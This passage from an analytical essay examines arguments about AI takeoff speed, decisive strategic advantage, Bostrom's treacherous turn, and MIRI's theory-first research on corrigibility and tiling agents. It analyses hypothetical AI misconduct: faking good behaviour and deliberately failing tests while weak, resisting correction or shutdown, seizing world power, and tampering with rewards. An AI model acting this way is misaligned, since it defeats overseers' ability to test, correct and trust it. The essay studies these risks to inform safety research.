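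The speed of linear growth also depends on the length of the time unit. A thousandfold gain takes almost a millennium if the unit is a year, but under three years if it is a day, a pace Bostrom would call moderate.

Bostrom works through a case in which recalcitrance falls. He supposes that a constant outside effort, c, has been doubling the system's capacity every eighteen months, roughly in line with past progress in chips and software. Steady effort can produce exponential growth only if R falls as 1/I. Adding the AI's own effort gives

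dI/dt = (c + I)I.

At the crossover, where I = c, the next doubling takes seven and a half months instead of eighteen. Capacity grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen months.

Bostrom offers this only as an illustration, and it has two weaknesses. He admits in an endnote that the effort behind better chips rose over time, as the industry spent more and hired more people, so part of the apparent fall in recalcitrance was a rise in effort. The example also assumes that research ability is proportional to capacity, so that a machine with ten times the capacity does ten times as much useful research. If research ability grows only with the logarithm of capacity, the AI adds much less to the effort and the curve no longer reaches infinity in a finite time.

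### Objections to the argument about speed

The researcher Katja Grace led a weekly online reading group on the book in 2014. In her post on chapter 4, *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), she restates the argument in ten steps and says she does not think it holds. She thinks the most controversial step concerns the period before the crossover. Bostrom has to assume either that human effort alone will produce explosive growth in a human-level AI, or that such an AI is already close to the crossover.

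Grace uses Google to show how far away a crossover can be. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is far too weak to notice. Google would approach a crossover only if its products helped with nearly everything its employees did.

A human-level AI could contribute more than a search engine because it could do the employees' jobs instead of saving them a few minutes. But a single copy would add only one researcher. To contribute more than a large project and the rest of the world combined, the AI would have to run in many copies or at very high speed, so an early crossover depends heavily on the hardware overhang.

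Grace also tested the assumption that attention and money speed up research, using renewable energy, a case she chose before looking at the results. Government funding rose steeply around 1980, after the 1979 oil crisis, but the measures of technical progress she found hardly responded, and some followed an almost straight line. This is a single example that she had not investigated further, but it counts against Bostrom's expectation that a rush of investment would bring an AI to the crossover quickly.

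Readers of Grace's post also challenged the overhang arguments. One asked why a human-level AI that could read at enormous speed would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. By the same reasoning, cheap hardware would already be in use by then. Another reader replied that a weaker system might be unable to use such resources, but conceded that the sudden change in what the system can use would then need explaining.

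The objection has held up well on content, because developers trained language models on much of the internet while the models were still far below human ability. The objection is less convincing on hardware, because a project with enough computers to train an AI can use the same computers to run many copies of it.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) uses Bostrom's equation to show that if recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, the growth rate of intelligence approaches a constant. He expects recalcitrance to rise because the easy improvements come first. He concludes that without exponential growth there is no intelligence explosion and much less risk of catastrophe.

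Contrary to what Benthall writes, Bostrom does mention rising recalcitrance. He describes the same loss of "low-hanging fruits" and expects it to slow the improvement of emulations, which are software copies of human brains. He argues that a takeoff can be fast even if recalcitrance rises moderately, as long as effort rises faster.

The equation supports him on this. Take O = I as before, but let R = 1 + I/1000, so that recalcitrance rises slowly from its starting level. In the long run growth is linear, as Benthall says, but the AI becomes a thousand times as intelligent in 7.9 units of time, compared with 6.9 if recalcitrance stayed constant. A takeoff depends on how steeply recalcitrance rises just above human ability, and we can't infer that from the eventual shape of the curve.

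Benthall's other argument concerns prediction, which he considers part of any kind of intelligence. He models a predictor that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. It can improve its calculations only until they are perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows. Its only intelligent way to improve its prior beliefs is to learn from data, which it has to get from the outside world. He infers that an AI can't improve itself much by rewriting its own algorithms.

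These ceilings exist, but Benthall does not show that they are near human ability. He also leaves open how hard it would be to acquire more hardware and data, the two things that make up Bostrom's overhangs. Benthall says his case is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that the ceiling might be close. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) favourable review of Bostrom's book, quotes Bengio as expecting that AI might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity that human intelligence also faces. Bengio thought this might explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. He presented this as an informed guess and thought that nobody could offer more. Brundage concludes that the book "hardly settles the issue" of takeoff speed.

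### How confident Bostrom was

Bostrom writes in the preface to *Superintelligence* that many of the book's points are probably wrong. He is more confident about takeoff, writing that if one happens, it "will likely be explosive". But the durations he considers likely range from minutes to years, so even a five-year takeoff would fit his prediction.

Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast was a much stronger claim than Bostrom's. He predicted a takeoff of weeks or hours and left only a "keyhole" for anything gradual. Years later, in a written exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, he still gave "quite high probability" to an AI not far above human level boosting itself to strong superintelligence, unless people had made it corrigible. A gradual takeoff would have seriously contradicted Yudkowsky's forecast, while Bostrom would have seen even a slow one as the less likely of two outcomes he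 took seriously.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom worries about a fast takeoff partly because one project could get far ahead of all the others. In chapter 5 he asks whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as enough of a lead in technology and other resources to achieve "complete world domination".

Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between rivals. For six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, the lag between the two countries ranged from one month, for human spaceflight, to sixty months, for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. A takeoff lasting days would be shorter than nearly any such gap, so the first project would finish before the second began. In a takeoff lasting decades, several projects would probably go through the process at the same time.

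In a moderate takeoff, a modest lead can grow. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human ability to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month twelve, but the rival doesn't reach the crossover until month fifteen. For those three months, the leader has a superintelligence while people are still doing most of the work on the rival's system.

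A project with such a lead might choose not to use it. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both argued for threatening or launching a first strike. Bostrom thinks that many of the restraints on governments might not apply to an AI. A government gains less and less from each addition to its territory, while an AI might value every additional resource equally. Human conspirators must also fear betrayal by one another, but an AI would have no fellow conspirators.

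*Superintelligence 8*, another post from the reading group, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's objection to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom concedes part of this in an endnote, where he writes that a superintelligence's advantage in technology may depend on its access to laboratory equipment. Hanson objected instead that no single project could outgrow the rest of the world.

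If an AI with harmful goals gained a decisive advantage, nobody could try again. Bostrom calls this a malignant failure and notes that the number of such failures will be "either zero or one". His version of the idea that there is only one critical try depends on the AI's lead as well as its goals.

### The treacherous turn

In chapter 8, Bostrom argues that testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well can fail completely as a precaution. An AI with harmful goals has the same reason to behave well during the test as an AI with good ones, because good behaviour gets it released. The harmful AI might also hide its progress by failing some of the harder tests on purpose. Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against its makers once it is strong enough to succeed.

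Bostrom's main scenario unfolds over "years and decades". Driverless vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as they get smarter, and people reasonably conclude from the data that smarter AI is safer. Then a project builds a much more general system. It passes every test, but the conclusion, which held for all the weaker systems, turns out to be false for this one.

An AI can make a treacherous turn without having planned to deceive anyone. Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this best by giving useful answers and earning the sponsor money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its earlier good behaviour was sincere in that it had no better option, and a test at that stage would have found nothing hidden.

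In a stranger variant, the AI malfunctions and lets its makers shut it down so that they will think they have learned something important and place more trust in its replacement, which has a similar goal.

The argument in chapter 8 does not depend on how fast the takeoff is, so someone who rejects everything in chapter 4 still has to answer it. The AI's behaviour changes when it becomes strong enough to get its way, whether that takes a day or fifty years. A slow takeoff would give people many more years of good behaviour to observe, but all of it would come from systems that were still too weak to gain by behaving badly.

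Testing can raise confidence in an AI's safety only up to a limit if an unsafe AI might imitate a safe one. Suppose engineers start out 60% confident that an AI is safe. They give a 30% chance that it is unsafe in a way that tests will reveal, and a 10% chance that it is unsafe but will imitate a safe one. If it passes every test, they can rule out the 30% case, and their confidence should rise to 60/70, or about 86%. Another thousand tests of the same kind would leave it at 86%. The limit depends on how likely they thought imitation was, which they cannot learn from the AI's behaviour alone.

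This reasoning applies only to an AI that can foresee what its makers would do, or that will later gain options it now lacks. Applying it more widely would put every well-behaved machine under permanent suspicion. Engineers may have independent grounds for thinking that a particular system meets neither condition. They might, for example, examine how it reaches its decisions. Bostrom doubted that such an examination would be enough, since a clever AI might suspect surveillance and adjust its thinking. But an AI that has only just become able to deceive people may be bad at it, and in a slow takeoff its makers would have longer to catch it.

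## How MIRI argued from takeoff to theory before experiments

Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued that a self-improving AI might leave people no time to correct it, and that tests might fail to reveal its faults. MIRI responded by looking for a mathematical account of trustworthy reasoning before anyone had a powerful AI to experiment on. Its researchers explained this choice in several texts between 2008 and 2015, beginning with one in which Yudkowsky explicitly relied on sudden jumps in ability. By 2015, Soares was arguing for theory in a way that didn't depend on how fast AI improved.

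### Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky drafted "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" in 2006, two years before its publication. He thought the greatest danger of AI was that people would conclude too early that they understood it. He took engineering as his model of real understanding. Engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand, even though no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program performs even simple multiplication. Civil engineers likewise can design a particular bridge to carry thirty-ton vehicles, with a safety margin, without knowing whether an arbitrary structure would carry them.

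Yudkowsky feared that AI researchers would accumulate working algorithms without understanding how they worked together. Natural selection produced human intelligence that way. Researchers who succeeded this way might believe, without good reason, that their AI was friendly.

He illustrated the limits of testing with a story about the US Army, which he admitted might be apocryphal. Researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it then classified all the remaining photographs correctly. But in the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. Testing on the remaining photographs was sound practice, but it could not reveal the problem because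 they had the same difference in weather.

Yudkowsky saw the same flaw in a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who wanted to train a simple system to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then use what it had learned as the goal of a more powerful AI. A weak AI could produce smiling faces only by pleasing people, but one with molecular factories might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces if the trained network classified those as happy too. Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tank story does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general. He had also replaced the proposal in 2004 with one in which people's expressions of agreement would train the AI's recognition of happiness. That would let people correct the AI as it learned, but Yudkowsky was worried about what would happen once it was strong enough to resist them.

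He thought an AI could correct some of its programmers' mistakes. If they had built it before Copernicus, it might have started out believing that the Sun circles the Earth, but it could have discovered the truth if they had given it sound methods of inference. A mistake in its goals is different, because an AI has no reason to replace the goals it has. Programmers could rewrite a weak AI without its consent, but he thought they could not do this to a superhuman one.

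Yudkowsky assumed that an AI's intelligence might jump arbitrarily far because he thought large jumps were probable, because he considered the assumption cautious, and because it discouraged people from proposing to build AI that they did not understand. The last reason is not evidence about how far AI might jump. Someone who already believes that builders must understand their designs has a motive to adopt the assumption, so in this chapter the case for theory partly supports the premise about speed that it is based on.

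The assumption led him to require that a safety method not depend on the programmers' ability to monitor the AI against its will, rewrite it, control its rewards or threaten it with force. If the first AI to pass some threshold decides the future, someone must also get it right "on the first try, before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard".

Yudkowsky also thought that if he was wrong about the jump, people could switch to making most AIs friendly, and their earlier preparation would still help. A plan designed for slow-growing AI, however, could fail catastrophically if a jump came. This version of the argument requires only that a sudden jump be a serious possibility. But it assumes that preparing for the jump takes little away from other work. A field with a handful of researchers would lose a lot if they spent years on theory and the takeoff turned out to be gradual, since they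 could have spent those years learning from the systems that people were actually building.

His other reasons for starting early do not depend on a sudden jump in capability. He expected the foundational work to take years, and he did not think anyone could add friendliness to a finished design at the last minute. He also thought that faster computers reduce the understanding needed to build an AI but do not make a safe one any easier to build.

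He also worried that the methods then maturing would prove to be the wrong ones. Neural networks were opaque, and programs that evolved by random variation might do more than their makers had selected them to do. People might have to redo thirty years of AI research to find methods suitable for a safe system. He suggested that an AI might keep its goals stable by proving that its changes to itself were correct, an idea that MIRI later pursued in its work on tiling agents.

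### From the 2012 survey to the 2014 agenda

Muehlhauser and Salamon's "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012) is about whether an intelligence explosion is likely and how people might control one. In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein cite it for the claim that a superintelligent system could develop tools and strategies that give it extraordinary power. They don't cite it for any claim about speed, correction or testing. An AI could acquire that power in a week or over thirty years, so the citation does not show that either paper relied on a hard takeoff.

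Soares and Fallenstein divide the alignment problem into three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers improve it, given that the initial version will certainly contain mistakes. Most of the agenda concerns the first question, which they called "highly reliable agent design" and thought offered the most problems researchers could already work on.

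### The circuit that worked as a radio

The agenda's main example of why testing falls short comes from an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One resulting circuit did not use the capacitors that a human designer would consider essential. Instead, the tracks on the circuit board acted as a radio receiver, and the circuit amplified a signal from a nearby computer.

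The algorithm could not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares returned to the example in July 2015 in "MIRI's Approach", a post on MIRI's blog. If Bird and Layzell had wanted a circuit that would work anywhere, they could never have discovered the problem by running more tests on a virtual board whose tracks could not carry radio signals. Soares expected the problem to be much larger with a search process smarter than a human.

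The experiment shows that a search can exploit features its designers never considered. It is weaker evidence that theory would do better than experiments. Bird and Layzell discovered the radio because they ran their search on a physical board. A mathematical proof about the virtual board would have omitted radio signals, as the simulation did, because nobody had thought of them. Soares wanted a theory of the search process itself that would explain why it should produce only satisfactory solutions. Neither he nor the agenda gives an example of a theory that would have ruled out the radio.

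Soares and Fallenstein want a formal understanding of the system in addition to testing. They consider even extensive testing inadequate when it is combined only with "a gut-level intuition" that the system will go on working outside the test environment. Researchers must also know exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and exactly why this particular system should solve it. Soares and Fallenstein concede that the second must wait until practical smarter-than-human systems exist, so by their own account theory can come before experiments only in defining the problem.

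### From Poe to Shannon

Soares and Fallenstein use chess to show why defining a problem matters. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. Poe knew about Charles Babbage's calculating machine, in which each step follows necessarily from the one before. He argued that in chess no move follows necessarily from the position on the board, and the opponent's reply is even less determined. He concluded that no machine could play chess and that the Turk must be a hoax. The Turk did have a person hidden inside, but Poe was wrong that machines couldn't play chess.

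In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess perfectly. From the current position, it lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every possible game has ended. The result is a tree whose branches end in wins, draws and losses. The computer then works backward from those endings. At each of its own turns it picks the move with the best result, and at each of its opponent's turns it assumes the reply that is worst for itself. When it gets back to the current position, it knows the best move.

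No real computer could search the full game tree of chess. If a typical position offers thirty legal moves and a game lasts eighty, counting both players, the tree has about 30^80, or 10^118, branches. Practical programs look only some way ahead and then estimate how good each position is. In Shannon's method, that estimate stands in for the value that the full tree would give. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion nearly half a century later, did not search the full tree.

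Soares and Fallenstein wanted an ideal solution for general intelligence like the one Shannon had described for computer chess. They expected it to be useless as a program but valuable as a standard for judging practical solutions. Without such a standard, they argued, people evaluating a real system would rely on intuition.

The comparison with Shannon supports MIRI's view that a precise standard is valuable, but Shannon had a much easier task. The rules of chess were already complete, and everyone agreed on what counts as winning. For a machine acting in the real world, researchers would have to define both the possible situations and the goal. And at worst, a flaw in a chess program's estimates loses the game, so Shannon didn't need his theory to provide the kind of assurance MIRI was looking for.

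Soares adds other precedents in MIRI's 2015 post. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out a theory of computation that proved useful once people had built computers. Andrey Kolmogorov put probability theory on firm foundations after philosophers and mathematicians had spent centuries reasoning themselves into paradoxes. Turing and Church are the better precedent for what MIRI was attempting, because people had used probability in gambling and insurance long before Kolmogorov. All these examples are successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attempts fail.

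### Problems that people cannot delegate

Soares and Fallenstein limited the agenda to problems that researchers could make progress on immediately and that ordinary AI research might not solve. They left out program verification, which uses mathematics to check that software does what it should, because many people were already working on it. They also wanted tools that would help with alignment in particular.

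Another condition was that the work could not be safely delegated to machines, and this is where MIRI relied most on the intelligence explosion. It argued that smarter-than-human machines may do much of the research on the way to superintelligence, so people should concentrate on the problems they cannot safely hand over. Computer vision is fairly safe to delegate because an agent with almost any goal benefits from seeing better, but corrigibility is not, and MIRI gave it as an example of work that people must do first.

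Soares and Fallenstein considered whether people could build a system that makes good enough decisions, use it only where they trust it, and have it work out a better theory of decisions. They replied that people did not know enough to set even that task. Someone who doesn't understand Bayesian reasoning, for example, can't ask a machine for better approximations to it. They would have to ask for "good ways to update probabilities" and would struggle to judge the answer.

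This argument depends on how well people can check work they could not have done themselves. A correct answer is sometimes easy to recognise, as when a computer checks each step of a proof. But this shows only that the theorem follows from its assumptions. People would still have to decide whether the theorem describes the property they care about, and Soares and Fallenstein thought that kind of understanding was missing.

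MIRI divided highly reliable agent design into four topics: how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself, Vingean reflection (reasoning about smarter agents), decision theory, and logical uncertainty. The last two look least like safety research.

In decision theory, MIRI gives the example of an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed. Defecting then earns 3 instead of 2 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way, so both get 1 when they could have had 2. A better theory would account for the fact that identical programs must make the same choice, and would also have to cover near-copies,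 such as a program that makes the same choice 98% of the time.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. A person may know every part of an elaborate machine and still not be able to work out which of two chutes a ball will come out of. Standard probability theory does not model this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner who knows how the machine is built also knows everything that follows from it. Any real agent faces the same difficulty when it predicts what a piece of software will do.

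Soares and Fallenstein argued that ordinary research might never solve these problems, because flawed methods could be good enough to build a smarter-than-human system. Causal reasoning, for example, might support a very capable AI that still acts badly in some situations. They granted that better theories could also help people build intelligent systems in general, but expected the theories to help alignment far more.

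That expectation is open to doubt. In MIRI's post, Soares notes that DeepMind's founders cited four signs that the time was right to start work on general AI, and that one was Shane Legg's thesis on how to solve reinforcement learning problems in principle. Soares offers this as evidence that such theory is useful, but it also suggests that foundational work can encourage people to start building sooner.

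### Designs that tolerate mistakes

Soares and Fallenstein describe a small version of the corrigibility problem, which they call the shutdown problem. An agent should shut down when someone presses a button, but have no reason to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it.

If the agent values carrying on more than shutting down, it gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button, and if it values shutting down more, it gains by getting the button pressed. It has no reason to interfere only when the two values are equal. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, was developing a method based on this idea called utility indifference, which Soares and Fallenstein considered a partial solution. One weakness of exact indifference is that the agent also has no reason to keep the button working.

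MIRI's researchers also did not think that penalising manipulation and deception would be enough, because an agent with a reason to resist correction would look for behaviour just outside the technical definitions of those words. They wanted the agent to reason in a way that gave it no incentive to deceive.

This part of the agenda does not require a hard takeoff, since an AI that became dangerous slowly could still resist correction. In a gradual takeoff, though, people could try many shutdown mechanisms on systems too weak to defeat them, so they would have less reason to begin with a mathematical version of the problem.

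### What changed in the revision

The revised agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), has no revision date and keeps the number of the original technical report. It also keeps the six research topics and the examples of the circuit and chess. Soares and Fallenstein mainly changed how they justify the work.

| Subject | Original agenda | Revised agenda |
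|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | In the main text, as the reason to ask what people cannot delegate | In a footnote |
| Danger if alignment theory lags | Someone learns enough to set off an intelligence explosion, and teams have incentives to cut corners | People build powerful AI long before they have the tools to use it safely |
| What must come first | "the theory" | "certain theoretical insights" |
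| Effect of the theory on designing aligned systems | "drastically easier" | "markedly easier" |
| Prospects | Promising progress seems possible | Progress seems possible, but full solutions are less certain |

The argument about delegation still applies after the first change. In the revision, Soares and Fallenstein write that as AI comes to rival people at scientific reasoning and planning, people will be able to delegate computer science research to it. That could happen over decades, with no runaway feedback. They still hold that nobody can safely delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent agent with a reason to deceive its programmers.

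They do not explain why they moved the intelligence explosion to a footnote. They may have come to think it less likely, or they may have wanted to persuade computer scientists who would have stopped reading at the phrase. The original version repeated Bostrom's point that an explosion is especially likely if an AI can get more hardware or improve its software, but even it did not say whether the explosion would take days, weeks or longer. Both versions recommend the same research whether smarter-than-human systems are ten years away or a hundred, but that range concerns when such systems arrive, not how fast they improve afterward.

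Both versions also predict mistakes in early systems. At one point the revision calls only for certain insights to come first, but it ends, like the original, with the aim of making sure that "theoretical understanding comes first".

### An argument for theory at any speed

In "MIRI's Approach", Soares writes that MIRI makes no strong claims about exactly how quickly AI systems will reach superintelligence. He says MIRI chose its research problems by asking what people would still not know how to do even if the task were much easier.

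Soares gives the example of a computer the size of Jupiter with a very simple goal, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. It has internet access and some robotic factories and laboratories. Diamond means carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms, and it doesn't matter what the computer takes apart to get the carbon. Soares argues that nobody knows how to write a program that would achieve this goal, even with that much computing power.

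To explain why, he compares this with a task that people do know how to solve by brute force. Imagine an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. In principle, a program could earn high scores as follows:

1. Treat every possible program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about how the box works.
2. Discard the hypotheses that disagree with what the box has done so far.
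3. Give more weight to the simpler hypotheses among those that remain.
4. Choose the answers that these hypotheses predict will score highest.

The method would take an absurd amount of computing, but it would work. It needs only the scores that each hypothesis predicts, so it never looks inside the hypotheses. The box has to be indestructible, or the program would probably find that the best plan is to open the box and change the scores.

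The diamond task provides no score, so the computer has to predict the future and count the diamond in its prediction. But a hypothesis that only predicts sensor readings does not identify which parts of it represent carbon atoms. The computer's model of the world may also change from describing matter as atoms to describing it as protons, neutrons and electrons, and later in terms of quantum mechanics. The computer would have to recognise diamond in each new description. A supervisor could provide a score by rewarding the computer whenever the supervisor thought it had done something useful, but Soares did not expect this to work for every system much more intelligent than its supervisor.

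Faster computers would not close this gap, since the example already assumes practically unlimited speed. Soares concludes that some of the necessary concepts are missing. He writes that most AI research, including deep learning (the training of large neural networks), is about finding practical ways to solve problems that people already know how to solve in principle. MIRI worked on problems that nobody knew how to solve even in principle.

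This argument doesn't depend on takeoff speed. It assumes that people need the missing concepts to build a safe system, and the human mind gives some reason to doubt that. People can want diamonds and recognise them, and they kept wanting them after physicists discovered quantum mechanics. Natural selection produced this ability without any theory. So a system can pursue a goal in the world even if nobody knows how to solve the general problem by brute force.

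Soares accepted that trial and error had led to many useful applications of AI, but he wanted theory for confidence in a system as well as for building it. He called extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient" for smarter-than-human machines. He thought people would need unusually high confidence in a superintelligent system before they began testing it in the real world. That requirement comes from the harm a failure could do, and it applies to a slow takeoff as well as a fast one.

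He said himself that the controversial part of the approach is the claim that solutions to these simplified problems will help people make AI safer whatever its design. A mathematical account of models that people can inspect might help them work out what to look for in a neural network. But it would not by itself make a trained network inspectable, and in 2015 nobody had used MIRI's theory in that way. MIRI's research team had three people, so it could work on only a few of the problems that the question raised.

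### How much depends on a hard takeoff

Takeoff speed matters most to whether theory has to come before experiments. Suppose an adequate theory takes twenty years to develop. If only a month separates the first AI that resembles a dangerous one from the dangerous AI itself, researchers must do almost all the work before they see anything like the system they are preparing for. If they have twenty-five years, they could wait for the early systems, study them and still finish in time. They might also need less than twenty years, because they could test their ideas on those systems.

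In the second case, starting early could still be wise, since nobody would know in advance how long the theory would take or how much time was left. Soares and Fallenstein made this kind of argument. They acknowledged that their work might prove irrelevant, but thought it better to risk wasting some effort than to try to produce all the relevant theory at the last minute. This argument justifies doing some theory early, but not a field that does little else.

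Takeoff speed also affects how much of the theory people could delegate to AI. A gradual takeoff could include years in which AI systems are good enough to help with mathematics but not good enough to deceive the people checking it. The longer that period lasted, the less theory people would have to complete beforehand. But they would need to know when it had ended, and if Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, they could not tell from an AI's good behaviour.

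## Self-modification, proof and the tiling-agent problem

The hard takeoff that Yudkowsky described requires an AI to redesign itself again and again. One bad change could corrupt the AI's goals, even if its makers gave the first version good ones. Researchers at MIRI's early workshops therefore looked for a way for an AI to keep its goals through any number of changes. In "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff modelled an AI that acts only after proving that the action serves its goal. They found that, because of Löb's theorem in logic, the simplest version of such an AI cannot approve even a copy of itself.

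### How small risks add up

Suppose an AI makes a billion changes to itself, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal error, meaning one that corrupts its goals for good. If the errors are independent, the chance that it makes none is

(1 − 1/10^9)^(10^9) ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

So an AI with a seemingly negligible risk of failure at each change would probably fail at some point. For a 99% chance of success, the risk per change has to be about one in 100 billion.

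| Risk of a fatal error per change | Chance of none in a billion changes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0045% |
| 1 in a billion | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 90% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99% |

Fallenstein gave the figure of one in 100 billion in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. She added that a risk this low would be enough but is not strictly necessary, because the calculation depends on assumptions that may not hold.

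One assumption behind the figure of 37% is that the errors are independent. If they all had the same cause, such as a flaw in the program that checks each change, and that flaw ruined either every change or none, a billion changes would be no riskier than one. The figure of one in 100 billion is safe either way, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 1%.

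The calculation also assumes that every change carries the same risk. If the first change has a 1% chance of a fatal error and each later change has a tenth of the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds about 1.1%, however many changes follow. The risk might fall like this if the AI got better at checking its own work, although its changes might also become more ambitious and therefore riskier.

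Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody can undo an error. If the AI or its makers caught and reversed 999 out of every 1,000 errors, a risk of one in 100 million per change would be low enough. Many errors are probably reversible, and an AI that damaged its own arithmetic would have good reason to restore the old version. Damage to its goals is harder to undo, for the reasons Yudkowsky gave in his 2008 chapter.

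The number of changes matters as much as the risk of each. A billion changes without human inspection would be a hard takeoff. If an AI instead went through 1,000 changes in ten years, about two a week, a risk of one in 100,000 per change would give it the same 99% chance of getting through them all without a failure. People could also examine each new version before the next. The argument for extreme reliability at every step is therefore much weaker if takeoff is gradual.

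Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested a more flexible way to limit the total risk. He proposed using a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. Let X be a score between 0 and 1 for the condition of the AI's goals, where 0 means a catastrophe from which it never recovers. Suppose each change leaves the expected value of X at least as high as before. If X starts at 0.99, its expected value never falls below 0.99. Since X can't exceed 1, the chance that it is still above 0 must be at least 99%, even after a billion changes.

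Under this rule, an AI could accept a risk if it expected enough improvement in return. On LessWrong, Fallenstein objected that the rule mostly restates what everyone wants, without explaining how to build an AI that satisfies it. Steinhardt thought the restatement was useful because it suggested rules for deciding when to act. For example, an AI might accept a risk now only if it expected to learn something that would reduce later risks.

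### Why MIRI turned to proof

Engineers would need about 300 billion tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was below one in 100 billion. The tests would also have to resemble the conditions that the AI will meet later, which Fallenstein told Muehlhauser was the greater difficulty. An early change to the AI must still have good results after the AI has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system, and nobody can simulate that without already having the resources of such an AI.

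Yudkowsky gave a related reason in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the LessWrong post that announced the paper in 2013. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, the statements it assumes. If the axioms are true, a billion proofs from them add almost no further risk, but if an axiom is false, many of the proofs may fail together. Proof would therefore replace a billion small independent risks with one shared risk, which people could try to reduce before starting the AI. He denied that the purpose was "some chimera of absolute safety-feeling".

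He thought proof was especially suited to the early stages of self-modification, because they would happen inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. But a cosmic ray can still hit a transistor and change a result. Fallenstein proposed proving how a program behaves on an ideal computer, then using error correction and ordinary probability to show that a real computer is very likely to behave the same way.

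She expected an AI to reason about some things, such as chairs, without proof. It might trust an image-recognition program based on the program's past performance, because it could recover from a mistake there. It should not use past performance as its basis for trusting the code that checks future changes to its goals. She also expected it to prove at least some facts about each of its own parts, such as how long the image program can take to finish.

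That surprised Muehlhauser, who pointed out that program verification scales very badly to large systems. Fallenstein replied that a future AI would be smarter than people and would not tire of tedious steps. People also find it hard to turn their sense of why a program works into a formal proof, and she thought designers could build an AI whose intuitions translated into proofs more easily. This was speculative, and it assumes that designers can choose how the AI represents its knowledge, which is much harder if the AI learns its own representations from data.

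### A parent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treat self-modification as a special case of one agent building another. An AI that rewrites its code builds a successor, which takes over its hardware. If the successor has nearly the same design and the same goals, and approves a similar successor of its own, the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They call such an agent a tiling agent.

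"Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" begins with a very simple world. The environment is deterministic, the agent knows how it works, and the agent either achieves its goal or does not. The agent reasons in a formal proof system called T, which consists of axioms about whole numbers and rules for deriving further statements from them. A computer can check every step of a proof in T.

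The first agent, the parent, follows one rule: it takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action achieves the goal. (The paper also permits actions that change nothing, so an agent that finds no proof can stay idle.)

In one of the paper's examples, the goal is for two registers in a computer to hold numbers that sum to 8 and multiply to 12. A parent working alone can try different pairs until it finds 2 and 6. It then proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, and writes 2 and 6 in the registers.

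Suppose the parent builds a successor to find the numbers. Building the successor is also an action, so the parent needs a proof that doing so will lead to the goal. The successor has the same rule and uses the same system T. The parent would like to reason as follows.

1. The successor's code allows it to write a pair of numbers only if it has found a proof in T that the pair meets the goal.
2. So for any pair that the successor writes, there is a proof in T that the pair meets the goal.
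3. So any pair that the successor writes does meet the goal.

The parent can establish the first two steps by examining the code. Step 3 also requires T to be sound, meaning that whatever T proves is true. Because the parent acts only on proofs in T, it would have to prove in T that T is sound.

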